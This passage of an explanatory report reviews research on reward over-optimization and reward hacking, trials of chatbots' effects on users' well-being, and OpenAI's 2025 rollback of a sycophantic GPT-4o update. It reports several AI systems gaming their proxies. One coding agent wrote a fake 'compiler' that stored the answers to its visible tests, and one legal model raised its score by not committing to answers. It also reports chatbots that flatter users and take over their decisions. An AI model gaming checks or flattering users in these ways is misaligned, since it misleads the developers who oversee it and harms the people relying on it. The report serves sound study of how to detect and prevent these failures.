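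Recent theory gives some support to the shape of the curve. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) derives a formula for weak optimization, *A*√KL + *B*·KL, which is the best-of-*n* formula with *A* in place of α and *B* in place of −β. With *A* and *B* estimated from items that several people had rated, the formula predicted the gain on other items better than *A* alone did. *A* reflects how closely the proxy tracks human ratings overall, while *B* also depends on how good the items far from the proxy's average are, so the curves for two proxies with the same correlation can bend differently. Choi and colleagues tested their forecasts only up to a KL of 0.10, less optimization than choosing the better of two answers. They also warn that a bend doesn't mean the curve will eventually turn down.

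Quality also rises and then falls when developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on people's preferences. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models this way to summarize Reddit posts and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries. The models that were freest to move away from their starting point did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data, and then got worse.

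The gap can also follow other patterns. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, so selecting on it does no harm. By contrast, the legal-reasoning model in *Better Call Reward* (2026) deteriorated almost at once. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step training run, its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50 to 33 percent while its proxy score rose, because it was learning to score better by not committing to an answer. A developer who checked its accuracy would have noticed the decline within the first tenth of training.

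More data raises the peak, but very slowly. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the best-of-*n* experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score they could reach grew with √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. By that formula, raising the best score by the same amount again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. Their theory also implies that the safe KL distance grows only with log *M*, so doubling it requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, log *M* fitted about as well as its square root, so the diminishing returns are more certain than the exact curve. They have not yet tested the rule on human preferences or on models that change through training.

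### Sudden collapses

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in four simulations: road traffic, a COVID epidemic, blood-sugar control for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote a true reward for each simulation and trained the agents on flawed versions of it, nine in all. Some flawed rewards gave the right goals the wrong weights, some replaced or left out a goal, and one measured traffic on only part of the road. They increased optimization strength mainly by training larger networks.

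For five of the nine flawed rewards, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those cases it fell suddenly, when networks beyond a certain size adopted a different strategy. Pan and colleagues call these sudden changes phase transitions. For one Atari proxy, the true reward fell with longer training, though not with larger networks.

Their best-known case involves cars joining a highway from a ramp. The true goal was mainly to keep commutes short, and the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the highway traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. The average speed went up because the cars on the highway far outnumbered those on the ramp and no longer had to slow down. But the average commute got longer because the people on the ramp were stuck. Someone who had tested only the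 small networks would have had little reason to expect this.

Proxies that were not obviously bad also failed like this. Pan and colleagues ran agents 30 times and measured the correlation between proxy and true reward across the runs. It was positive for every pair except speed and commute time, including pairs for which the true reward later fell. The correlations were still informative, since the most highly correlated pairs did not fail and the negatively correlated one failed worst. Unlike correlations between people, they describe the results of a system's actions, but only of actions the agent already takes. If the agent has never tried stopping on the ramp, the correlation contains no information about what would happen if it did.

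Pan and colleagues then tested whether a program could spot the problematic agents without access to the true reward. Three simple detectors measured how differently an agent would act from a trusted agent, usually a small one, in the same situations. The detectors were scored by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen problematic agent as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing scores 50 percent, and a perfect detector scores 100 percent.

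In the merging task with the speed proxy, 7 problematic agents and 16 acceptable ones made 112 pairs of one problematic and one acceptable agent. One detector ranked 59 of these pairs correctly, an AUROC of 52.7 percent, but it reached 88.9 percent on another traffic task. All three detectors scored below 60 percent on at least one of the five tasks, but they failed on different tasks. On the epidemic task, one scored 45.2 percent and another 88.1 percent. A developer would have had to know in advance which detector suited the coming failure. These figures are rough because each task had between 10 and 23 agents, and better detectors may exist. But any detector that compares agents with a trusted one has a basic weakness, because an agent can differ from the trusted one by being better.

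If the target declines smoothly, a developer can measure it on weaker systems and extend the curve. This method gives false confidence when the decline is sudden, because the weaker systems are following a different strategy.

### Whether larger models do worse

In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) survey research on reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its designers wanted. They set out to explain why reward hacking gets worse as models get smarter. The simulations fit the premise that it does, but the evidence from language models is mixed.

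Gao and colleagues compared models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold score peaked at nearly the same distance for both. In the summarization experiment, the smallest model deteriorated most. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer safe questions about images and refuse risky ones, using a crude reward that favored refusals. A much stronger model judged 42.6 percent of the answers from a 2-billion-parameter model to be hacking, compared with 18.3 percent from a 32-billion-parameter one. But even the largest model did worse than before this training in 54.9 percent of comparisons.

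In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), coding agents built 30 pieces of software, from a small file reader to an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that combined them. Nearly all the agents did almost perfectly on the visible tests, so those scores could not distinguish good software from bad. The gap between visible and hidden test scores was smaller for stronger models but larger for bigger projects. At the 90th percentile, it grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the amount of code. One agent gamed the visible tests by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored their answers. Part of the gap, however, comes from agents that tried honestly to make the parts of a program work together and failed.

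The result that best supports the pessimistic view comes from creative writing. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used small language models as judges to train other models to write stories, and a larger judge to rate the stories. When the small judge reasoned before giving its verdict, an 8-billion-parameter writer's quality peaked at around training step 130, and a 4-billion-parameter writer's at around step 320. Two smaller writers were still near their best when the recorded run ended at about step 460. With judges that gave a verdict immediately, larger writers did better.

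Their experiment also undermines the common practice of choosing a proxy by how well it agrees with existing data. The judges that reasoned first were more accurate on a fixed set of stories, but in seven of eight matched comparisons the quicker judges trained the writer with the higher peak. Good agreement therefore doesn't guarantee that a judge will stay reliable once a model is trained to write for it.

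One explanation could reconcile these results. A more capable model is better both at finding flaws in its reward and at the real task, and training favors whichever earns more reward. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) gives direct evidence for this. In its experiments, models hacked, then largely stopped, then started again when honest solutions earned too little reward. On easier problems, one of the two models never went back to hacking. When the researchers capped the number of correct solutions that earned credit, both models returned to hacking sooner.

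If that is right, the behavior of an AI system that maximizes well-being scores won't depend on its size alone. Helping someone find purpose is hard and slow, while getting them to answer a survey more generously may be easy. A more capable system might be better at both.

### Predicting a jump

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues that developers can learn only a limited amount from smaller models or from snapshots taken during training, because a new behavior can appear suddenly after a small increase in size or training. But it adds that the mechanisms inside the model may develop gradually even when the behavior appears suddenly.

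A formula in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) helps explain how steady training can produce a jump. For each batch of training, the weight of a behavior changes on a logarithmic scale by:

Δθ = κη · π · *Ā*

Here π is the share of responses that show the behavior, *Ā* is how much better than average those responses score, and κη is a constant of the training method. Growth is slow at first because training rarely reinforces a behavior that rarely occurs. If *Ā* stays constant, a behavior takes roughly 100 times as long to go from 0.1 to 0.2 percent of responses as from 10 to 20 percent. When it reaches 0.2 percent, about half the time before it takes over has passed, yet a test of 200 conversations would still miss it two times out of three.

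Under the right conditions, researchers can predict when cheating will take over during training. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, trained models on coding problems with known loopholes and recorded 325 runs. How often a model cheated at first did not determine when cheating took over. But from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, their simulator predicted when at least half of a 4-billion-parameter model's attempts would be cheating, with an average error of 11.3 percent. Estimates based on five real runs of the larger model had an error of 23.5 percent.

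A model's internals may also show early signs of hacking. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a probe for a learned precursor of hacking. Models that were hacking less than 5 percent of the time but scored high on the probe reached 37 percent soon afterwards. Models that were already hacking 15 to 30 percent of the time but scored low reached only 25 percent. A developer who looked only at behavior would have worried more about the second group.

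These two results are the most encouraging sign that developers might get a warning during development, but both depend on researchers knowing what the hack looks like. Cheating on a coding test is easy to define, but nobody has a comparable way to detect a conversation that makes someone feel better while their sense of purpose declines.

### What the experiments treated as the truth

None of these experiments used a measure of human well-being as the true target. The true scores came from reward models, AI judges, hidden tests and formulas in simulators. Choi and colleagues did use human ratings, but people rated pieces of text, not their own lives. Pan and colleagues mention well-being in their introduction as an example of something so hard to measure that engineers use clicks and viewing time instead, but they didn't simulate it.

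Some of these scores are doubtful even as measures of quality. The large judge in the creative-writing experiment was trained on Reddit votes, and it agreed with 79 percent of the votes it hadn't seen. In one run, when the writing model reached its highest score from this judge, 94 percent of its stories began with the same line, which most readers would consider a serious fault. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their setup, which can't capture any gap between what people choose and what they really want.

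The true scores were also available immediately, so the researchers could plot them throughout training. A developer who wanted to track users' sense of purpose might wait months for each data point.

Most of the proxies were also imperfect attempts to measure the target. A system that raises pleasant feelings when its developers meant purpose has a different problem. The closest parallel is the diabetes simulation, where the proxy was the patient's medical risk and the true reward was the expected cost of treatment to a patient who couldn't easily afford it. Larger networks prescribed more insulin, which lowered the risk but cost more than it saved in hospital visits. The true reward fell gradually, and a doctor who looked only at the patient's blood sugar would have seen the treatment improve.

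## Whether chatbots that please people also improve their lives

Researchers have also run trials in which people use chatbots and answer questions about their own lives. These trials measure human well-being, which the optimization experiments did not, though nobody had trained the chatbots to raise a well-being score. They show whether a chatbot that people enjoy more also leaves them better off. In the largest of the longer trials, the more enjoyable chatbots briefly lifted people's mood but had no detectable effect on their mental health or social lives after a month. A few other trials found benefits, including one that measured feelings, life satisfaction and meaning.

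### Setting how much a chatbot acts like a friend

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the month-long trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. The researchers wanted to vary how "relationship-seeking" a chatbot was. Its answers contain humor, apparent emotions, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the user as a friend if it is relationship-seeking, and are formal and businesslike if it is relationship-avoiding.

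To control this trait, they used a steering vector. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer:

*h′* = *h* + *λv*

Here *h* is the original activation, *v* is the steering vector and *λ* sets how much of it to add. Kirk and colleagues trained *v* on nearly 16,000 pairs of answers, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding, so that adding *v* made the first kind more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. The trial set *λ* to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At 0 the model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, behaved as usual.

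The researchers steered the chatbot instead of instructing it to be warm or cold, because users can undo an instruction. When simulated users asked for a different manner partway through a conversation, instructed models shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered ones shifted by less than 0.25 points. In a separate study with 297 people, perceived relationship-seeking rose linearly with *λ*, with little loss of coherence in the answers.

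On standard tests, the vector also increased sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The sycophancy score rose from 37 percent at *λ* = −1.5 to 89 percent at *λ* = 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. Participants with a warmer chatbot therefore probably had a more sycophantic one too, and the trial can't separate the effects of the two traits.

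For the main trial, the researchers recruited 2,028 British adults who matched the census on age, gender and race. A third had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year, mostly through general-purpose chatbots. Each participant talked to one of the five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned half of them to discuss emotional and personal matters and the other half to debate British government policy. Some chatbots had a memory of earlier conversations. About 90 percent of participants stayed to the end. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again a month later.

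### Liking and wanting

After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100 on how engaging, likeable and helpful it was. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions (*λ* above 0) 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones (*λ* below 0). By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19. Psychologists call the fall habituation, meaning that people enjoy a pleasure less as they get used to it. Participants rated both kinds of chatbot about equally helpful throughout.

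A company that ran a one-session test would have picked the same winner as one that waited four weeks, but it would have overestimated the margin almost threefold. If both trends had continued, the margin would have disappeared after about eleven more sessions. Nobody has tested whether this would happen, and habituation often slows down.

Kirk and colleagues conclude from this that the reward signal used in training overstates how much people will like relationship-seeking behavior later, because developers usually collect preferences from single interactions, when a relationship-seeking chatbot is most appealing. The signal therefore fails to predict even users' own future ratings, which is a separate problem from whether the chatbot improves their lives.

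Engagingness and likeability peaked at *λ* = 0.5 and were lower at 1, perhaps because people found a machine's displays of emotion excessive. The trial tested only five settings, so the true peak could be somewhat above or below 0.5. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they had become steadily more relationship-seeking. The median model from 2025 matched a *λ* of about 0.28, so developers could still raise their ratings by making models more relationship-seeking.

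Unlike the proxy scores in the optimization experiments, these ratings eventually fell as the chatbot became warmer, so a company following them would not keep increasing the warmth. But it would stop near 0.5, the setting at which users became most attached.

The researchers measured attachment because how much people want something can differ from how much they like it. Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but people with addictions may want something more and more while enjoying it less. The trial measured wanting mainly by asking participants each week how far they agreed that they felt sad their conversations were over. Agreement was 6 points higher with the warm chatbots than with the cold ones. It rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warmer ones. Participants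 who had used warm chatbots also rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future almost 6 points higher.

Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that it is normal for attachment to grow as novelty fades in friendships and marriages. They were concerned because participants' sense of being understood fell at the same time, by 1.7 points a week, and slightly faster with warmer chatbots. About 45 percent of participants came to like and want their chatbot more, but 23 percent wanted it more while liking it less. The researchers estimated that giving 23 people a warm chatbot instead of a cold one would produce one extra case of this second pattern. Among people who also discussed their feelings with the chatbot, they estimated one extra case for every 11 people.

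"Wanting" may be too strong a word for some of this. People can be sad that an enjoyable course has finished without craving another lesson, and most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose their chatbot. As a behavioral test, the researchers offered participants extra time to say goodbye. Forty-four percent took it, with no detectable difference overall between the warm and cold versions. There is good evidence that attachment increased, but less that participants developed something like dependence.

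Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, for signs that it had undermined users' own judgment about what to believe, value or do. According to The Decoder, most conversations about personal questions were helpful, but users at first gave good ratings to the harmful ones too. The study judged conversations, so it doesn't establish how those users' lives went afterwards. But it does suggest that ratings can reward a chatbot for taking over users' decisions, which reduces their autonomy.

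### Mood now and health later

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants who discussed personal matters recorded their mood immediately before and after each conversation. The warm chatbots improved it by about 2.5 points more than the cold ones. The improvement from warm chatbots shrank by 0.12 points per session, while the effect of cold chatbots showed no change distinguishable from zero. Based on the two estimated slopes, the warm chatbots' advantage fell by a little under half over the month. The researchers call the benefit fleeting, and it did decline, but some of it probably remained at the end.

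The longer-term measures were questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social ties, which participants filled in before and after the month. Because many of the answers rose and fell together, the researchers combined them into an emotional-health score, which mainly reflects well-being, depression and anxiety, and a social-health score, which reflects loneliness and social connections. The effects of warm chatbots differed from those of cold ones by 0.00 SD on emotional health (95 percent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and by 0.04 SD on social health (−0.02 to 0.10).

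The first of these results is much more informative than a typical null result. The interval is narrow enough to rule out an average benefit or harm as large as the roughly 0.1 SD improvement in the trial that paid people to leave Facebook. It doesn't rule out serious harm to a few vulnerable people, because such harm would barely change the average over a general sample. The study also compares one chatbot with another, so it doesn't show whether either was better than no chatbot.

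The topic of conversation mattered slightly more than the chatbot's manner. After a month, people who talked about their feelings had emotional health 0.06 SD lower than people who debated policy, even though they had liked their conversations more at first. A comparison with people who had only one session suggests that debating policy helped, while talking about feelings neither helped nor harmed. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the one-session study, so this comparison is weaker than the others.

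The same institute ran a trial of personal advice, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). The 2,302 participants, all British adults, talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76 percent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, and they followed it more than 60 percent of the time even when the stakes were high.

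The advice left participants no better off than those who had talked about hobbies. Immediately afterwards, their combined well-being score was 0.09 lower (interval −0.15 to −0.03), which is unsurprising after 20 minutes discussing a personal problem. By the follow-up, the difference was −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04). Chatbots given participants' personal details did slightly better than those without them, but no better than the hobby chat.

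People who had followed the advice rated it about 1 point higher on a 5-point scale for making them feel better than people who had not. The gap was the same in the hobby group. A company that asked its users whether the advice had helped would get encouraging answers. It would need a control group like the hobby group to learn that advice about serious problems had done no more for people than tips about gardening or chess. Like the steering trial, this trial had no group without a chatbot, so both kinds of conversation might have helped a little or not at all. It also covered only one session and used a filter that blocked harmful answers.

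Trials with other comparison groups have found benefits for mood. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), some participants had brief conversations with a chatbot about emotional topics, and others wrote about the same topics in a journal. The chatbot group reported greater happiness afterwards, which fits the early sessions of the steering trial. Journaling is a reasonable comparison because it controls for the effect of thinking about the topic. But the trial measured momentary happiness, the outcome that a conversation with a pleasant chatbot is most likely to improve.

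Contact with a person may relieve loneliness more than contact with a chatbot. beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports on an experiment by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues, who compared daily contact with a highly supportive chatbot and daily contact with a randomly chosen human peer. According to the headline, the stranger reduced loneliness more. Li and colleagues note that brief conversations with chatbots have immediate benefits, but that it was unclear whether these would add up over repeated use.

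### What people do less of

A chatbot can harm someone even if no conversation with it is unpleasant, because using it may replace something better. The theory of limited resources predicts this kind of harm, but measures taken at the end of a conversation would miss it.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested AI's effects by taking it away. They recruited 625 American adults who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services for two weeks in one group and one day in the other. They chose this approach because experiments that give people a chatbot mainly measure its effects on new users. One example is the four-week trial with 981 participants in Fang, Liu and colleagues' *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*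 (2025). People who have relied on AI for years may be affected differently.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. People in the two-week group also met others in person more often and felt they had more social support, and they did not work any less. Some said they asked relatives for recipes or thought through ideas with colleagues when they would normally have asked a chatbot. Their emotional state did not change detectably, so a developer who tracked only that would have missed the social effect.

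One reason for caution is that everyone in the study had said they would give up AI for $40 a week, so the sample leaves out the people who depend on it most. Participants also knew what they had given up and may have expected to become more sociable. About 26 percent of the one-day group dropped out before the end, compared with 14 percent of the two-week group, although the results were similar after the researchers adjusted for this. The effect was small (0.10 SD), and the evidence that it wasn't due to chance was only moderate (p = 0.03). The result would be more convincing if another team replicated it.

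It also fits some of the evidence on sycophancy. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Lujain Ibrahim and others whose title is its main finding, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*. According to Zhao and colleagues, the paper also found little change in broader psychological well-being.

Studies of AI companions report larger associations, but they are mostly surveys. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; final version in *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026) covers 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. Users who relied on chatbots for companionship reported lower well-being. The association was strongest, at −0.47, when companionship was the main reason for use, according to *People With AI Friends Feel Worse*.

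A Stanford article (2026) about the university's own research describes the result as chatbots making some people feel worse. A survey can't establish that, because lonely people are more likely to want an artificial companion. The same association would appear if the companions had no effect or even helped a bit.

The team got better evidence in *Living with AI Companions* (2026) by following people over time. They surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them answered a second survey about a year later. Using chatbots for companionship predicted lower well-being later, and less contact with other people appeared to account for the link. This matches what happened when people went without AI for two weeks. But 63 percent of the original users did not answer the second survey, and the researchers could only correct for this statistically. People who were already becoming lonelier might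 also have turned to chatbots more.

### Purpose, competence and autonomy

Kirk and colleagues' trial had no questionnaire on meaning or purpose and no question about life satisfaction. The closest it came to meaning or purpose was one item in the general well-being scale, the WHO-5, about whether people's daily lives had been filled with things that interest them. The trial's result of 0.00 SD therefore measures how people had been feeling, and its other score covers their social ties.

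Suppose the new father had taken part and spent ten minutes every evening discussing his career doubts with a warm chatbot. He might have felt relieved enough each time to put off doing anything about them. The trial would have recorded a small lift in his mood and no change in his anxiety. The data would not have shown whether he had come to find his life more or less worthwhile.

For each study whose measures are known in some detail, the table lists the kinds of measure used. Scales of depression and anxiety are under "hedonic" because their questions are mostly about feelings. A dash means the study had no measure of that kind.

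| Study | Compared with | Hedonic | Evaluative | Eudaimonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | A colder chatbot | Mood, depression, anxiety, general well-being | — | — |
| Luettgau and colleagues | A chat about hobbies | Mood, depression, anxiety | Merged into a single score | Merged into a single score |
| *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* | Journaling | Momentary happiness | — | — |
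| Zhao and colleagues | One day without AI | Emotional state | Part of a broader scale | Competence, autonomy |

The trial that comes closest to testing all three kinds of measure is also the most favorable to chatbots. *Structured AI Dialogues Can Increase Happiness and Meaning in Life* tested four chatbots against a control chatbot in a trial of 2,922 people. Each of the four guided people through one exercise based on psychological research: savoring good experiences, expressing gratitude to a friend or relative, reflecting on what gave their lives meaning, or retelling their life story as a hero's journey. All four improved feelings, life satisfaction and meaning in life compared with the control, and reduced anxiety and depressed mood. People who were anxious or depressed at the start also benefited.

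This is the best evidence that a chatbot can raise the measures together. The savoring exercise directs people toward pleasant experiences, yet it also increased their sense of meaning, so a developer who wanted to increase purpose but aimed at pleasure would, by luck, have increased both. However, people in a good mood may score themselves higher on questions about meaning, and people who have just listed their sources of meaning will recall them more easily when they fill in a questionnaire. Researchers could check whether the benefits went beyond these effects by asking again months later or by looking at what people did differently.

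The experimenters had also chosen those four strategies because earlier research linked them to happiness and meaning. A system that searched freely for whatever raised people's mood might settle on savoring, or on flattery, which takes less effort from the user.

Zhao and colleagues' follow-up hints that everyday use of AI may weaken people's sense of being capable and in charge without affecting how they feel. Two weeks after the trial, when people could use AI again, those who had gone without it for two weeks scored 0.18 SD higher than the others on both competence and autonomy. Neither difference had been detectable when the trial ended, so a trial without a follow-up would have missed them. There was still no clear effect on emotional state, at 0.08 SD.

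This evidence is only suggestive, though. About 440 of the 625 participants answered the follow-up. The gap between the estimates of 0.18 and 0.08 could be due to chance, and the result for autonomy was borderline significant after correction for multiple tests. People may also have felt more capable because they had completed a difficult two-week challenge, in which case we could infer little about ordinary use of AI.

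Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), a survey of Claude users, found that how people approached AI was more closely linked to their well-being than how much they used it. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, reports that the company surveyed 2,192 users in March and 624 of them again in September. It asked about relationships, life satisfaction (an evaluative measure), and capability and self-knowledge (closer to eudaimonic measures). Deliberate use was associated with higher well-being, while time spent on Claude.ai was barely related to it. Young adults reported the steepest fall in how capable they felt.

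The study is correlational, and Anthropic, which sells the product, conducted it. People whose lives are going well may find it easier to use AI deliberately, and young adults could feel less capable for many reasons, including a difficult job market. Still, by asking about capability separately, Anthropic found something that a single question about life satisfaction might have missed.

Luettgau and colleagues may already have the data for a more direct comparison. Their battery included the UK statistics office's well-being questions. The standard set covers how satisfied people are with their lives, how happy and how anxious they felt yesterday, and whether they feel that what they do is worthwhile. The researchers combined these answers with those from nine other questionnaires, on topics including sleep and physical symptoms, into one score. If career advice had left people less happy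 but more convinced that what they did was worthwhile, the two effects could have cancelled out in that score. Reporting the four answers separately for each group would be an easy way to check.

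## What tests on users can detect before release

Most chatbot trials have studied versions that people could already use. A developer could run the same kind of trial on a new version before releasing it, and has far more users to recruit from. Five conditions determine whether the trial would reveal that the new version raises its proxy at the expense of the intended target:

1. The trial measures the intended target, or something that reliably changes with it.
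2. The target changes before the trial ends.
3. Enough people take part for the change to stand out from chance.
4. The people and situations in the trial include separating cases, where the proxy and the target favor different answers.
5. Someone with the power to delay the release acts on the result.

The trial has to meet all five conditions. Suppose a company wants its chatbot to give people more purpose but trains it using measures of their mood. A trial with a million users and an excellent purpose questionnaire could still miss the effect on new fathers if it lasted only two weeks or if few users had small children. If the results arrived after launch, they would be too late to inform the decision to release.

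Ordinary A/B tests have plenty of users but often measure the wrong thing. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues found that sycophantic chatbots make human interaction less satisfying. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) adds that, after three weeks, people with the more sycophantic chatbots were also more likely to return to them. A company that counted only return visits would have considered those chatbots a success.

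### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a failed release test involves an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained what had gone wrong.

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each update, its engineers often tested many small training changes separately, then combined them in one model. The changes in this update included better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

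The new signal was reasonable to try, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) infers that OpenAI had trained a model to predict users' clicks, and that this model proved too easy to over-optimize.

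OpenAI then ran its usual checks. The new model generally did well on fixed sets of test questions, including those about behavior. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. The company judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Its safety tests focused mainly on malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. None of the release tests tracked sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

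Experienced staff also talked to the model in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", and some reported that its behavior felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarizes a New York Times investigation, which reported that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone did find the new version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. Management approved it anyway because users of that version came back more often. In both accounts, some staff had doubts and the company gave more weight to the metrics.

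OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

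### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI did not want a sycophantic chatbot, and its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. The main problem was that the company's A/B test tracked clicks and usage, and a flattering chatbot can do well on both. A larger sample would not have helped, as with Gallup's income survey.

The length of the test mattered less for detecting sycophancy than it would have for detecting any effect on people's lives, because a reader can recognize flattery in a single answer. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

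The A/B test probably included separating cases, because even a small group of ChatGPT users will bring it some bad plans and mistaken beliefs, and agreeing with those pleases the user without helping. But a total of thumbs-up clicks combines these conversations with all the others. The test may also have lacked some separating cases. OpenAI found that the chatbot's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse. Lambert points out that features like this are extremely hard to test, because a developer would have to invent users covering the whole range of normal use.

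The testers' doubts were OpenAI's only warning, and it did not act on them, a decision it now says was wrong. Lambert finds the decision understandable because a company checks something like hundreds of signals before a release and can easily believe that they cover everything that matters. Researchers are also used to trusting measurements over hunches.

OpenAI recognized the problem within days of the release, which is somewhat reassuring, but flattery is easy to see, and users could point to absurd examples. A chatbot that slowly eroded people's sense of purpose might never write a sentence that anyone would object to. Milder sycophancy had lasted longer. According to The Decoder, the March version that OpenAI restored also had sycophancy problems, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been getting emails since that month from users who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody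 ever had.

### Whether the changes held

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

OpenAI kept at least part of this promise for GPT-5, released that August. *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes the results from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. OpenAI also measured sycophancy in early A/B tests, the kind of test that had missed it in April, and found it 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent less common among paying ones. *GPT-5s Are Alive* welcomes the improvement but warns that training against obvious flattery may eventually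 produce flattery that people don't notice. The score could then fall without users being any better off.

Other gaps remained. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reported that GPT-5 had made meaningful improvements in avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. In October 2025 the company announced, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models. When it tried its new tests on the version of GPT-5 from August, the results were poor, as OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* shows:

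| Test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance (new test) | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health (new test) | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Intent to self-harm (an area OpenAI had long tested) | 87.4% | 93.3% |

The percentages are shares of answers that met OpenAI's standards. They don't describe ordinary use, because the company deliberately chose difficult conversations. The tests may also differ in difficulty. Still, the model did worst in the areas the company had only just begun to test, and it improved greatly within two months. This is what one would expect if developers mostly fix what they measure.

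The evidence on later models is mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* reports that the model answers more safely than its predecessor in higher-risk situations, including some where the danger is clear only from the context. But *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the group, Common Sense Media, found failures in five key areas. Some users complain that ChatGPT is as sycophantic as ever, though a journalist's five tests in TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* suggested otherwise.

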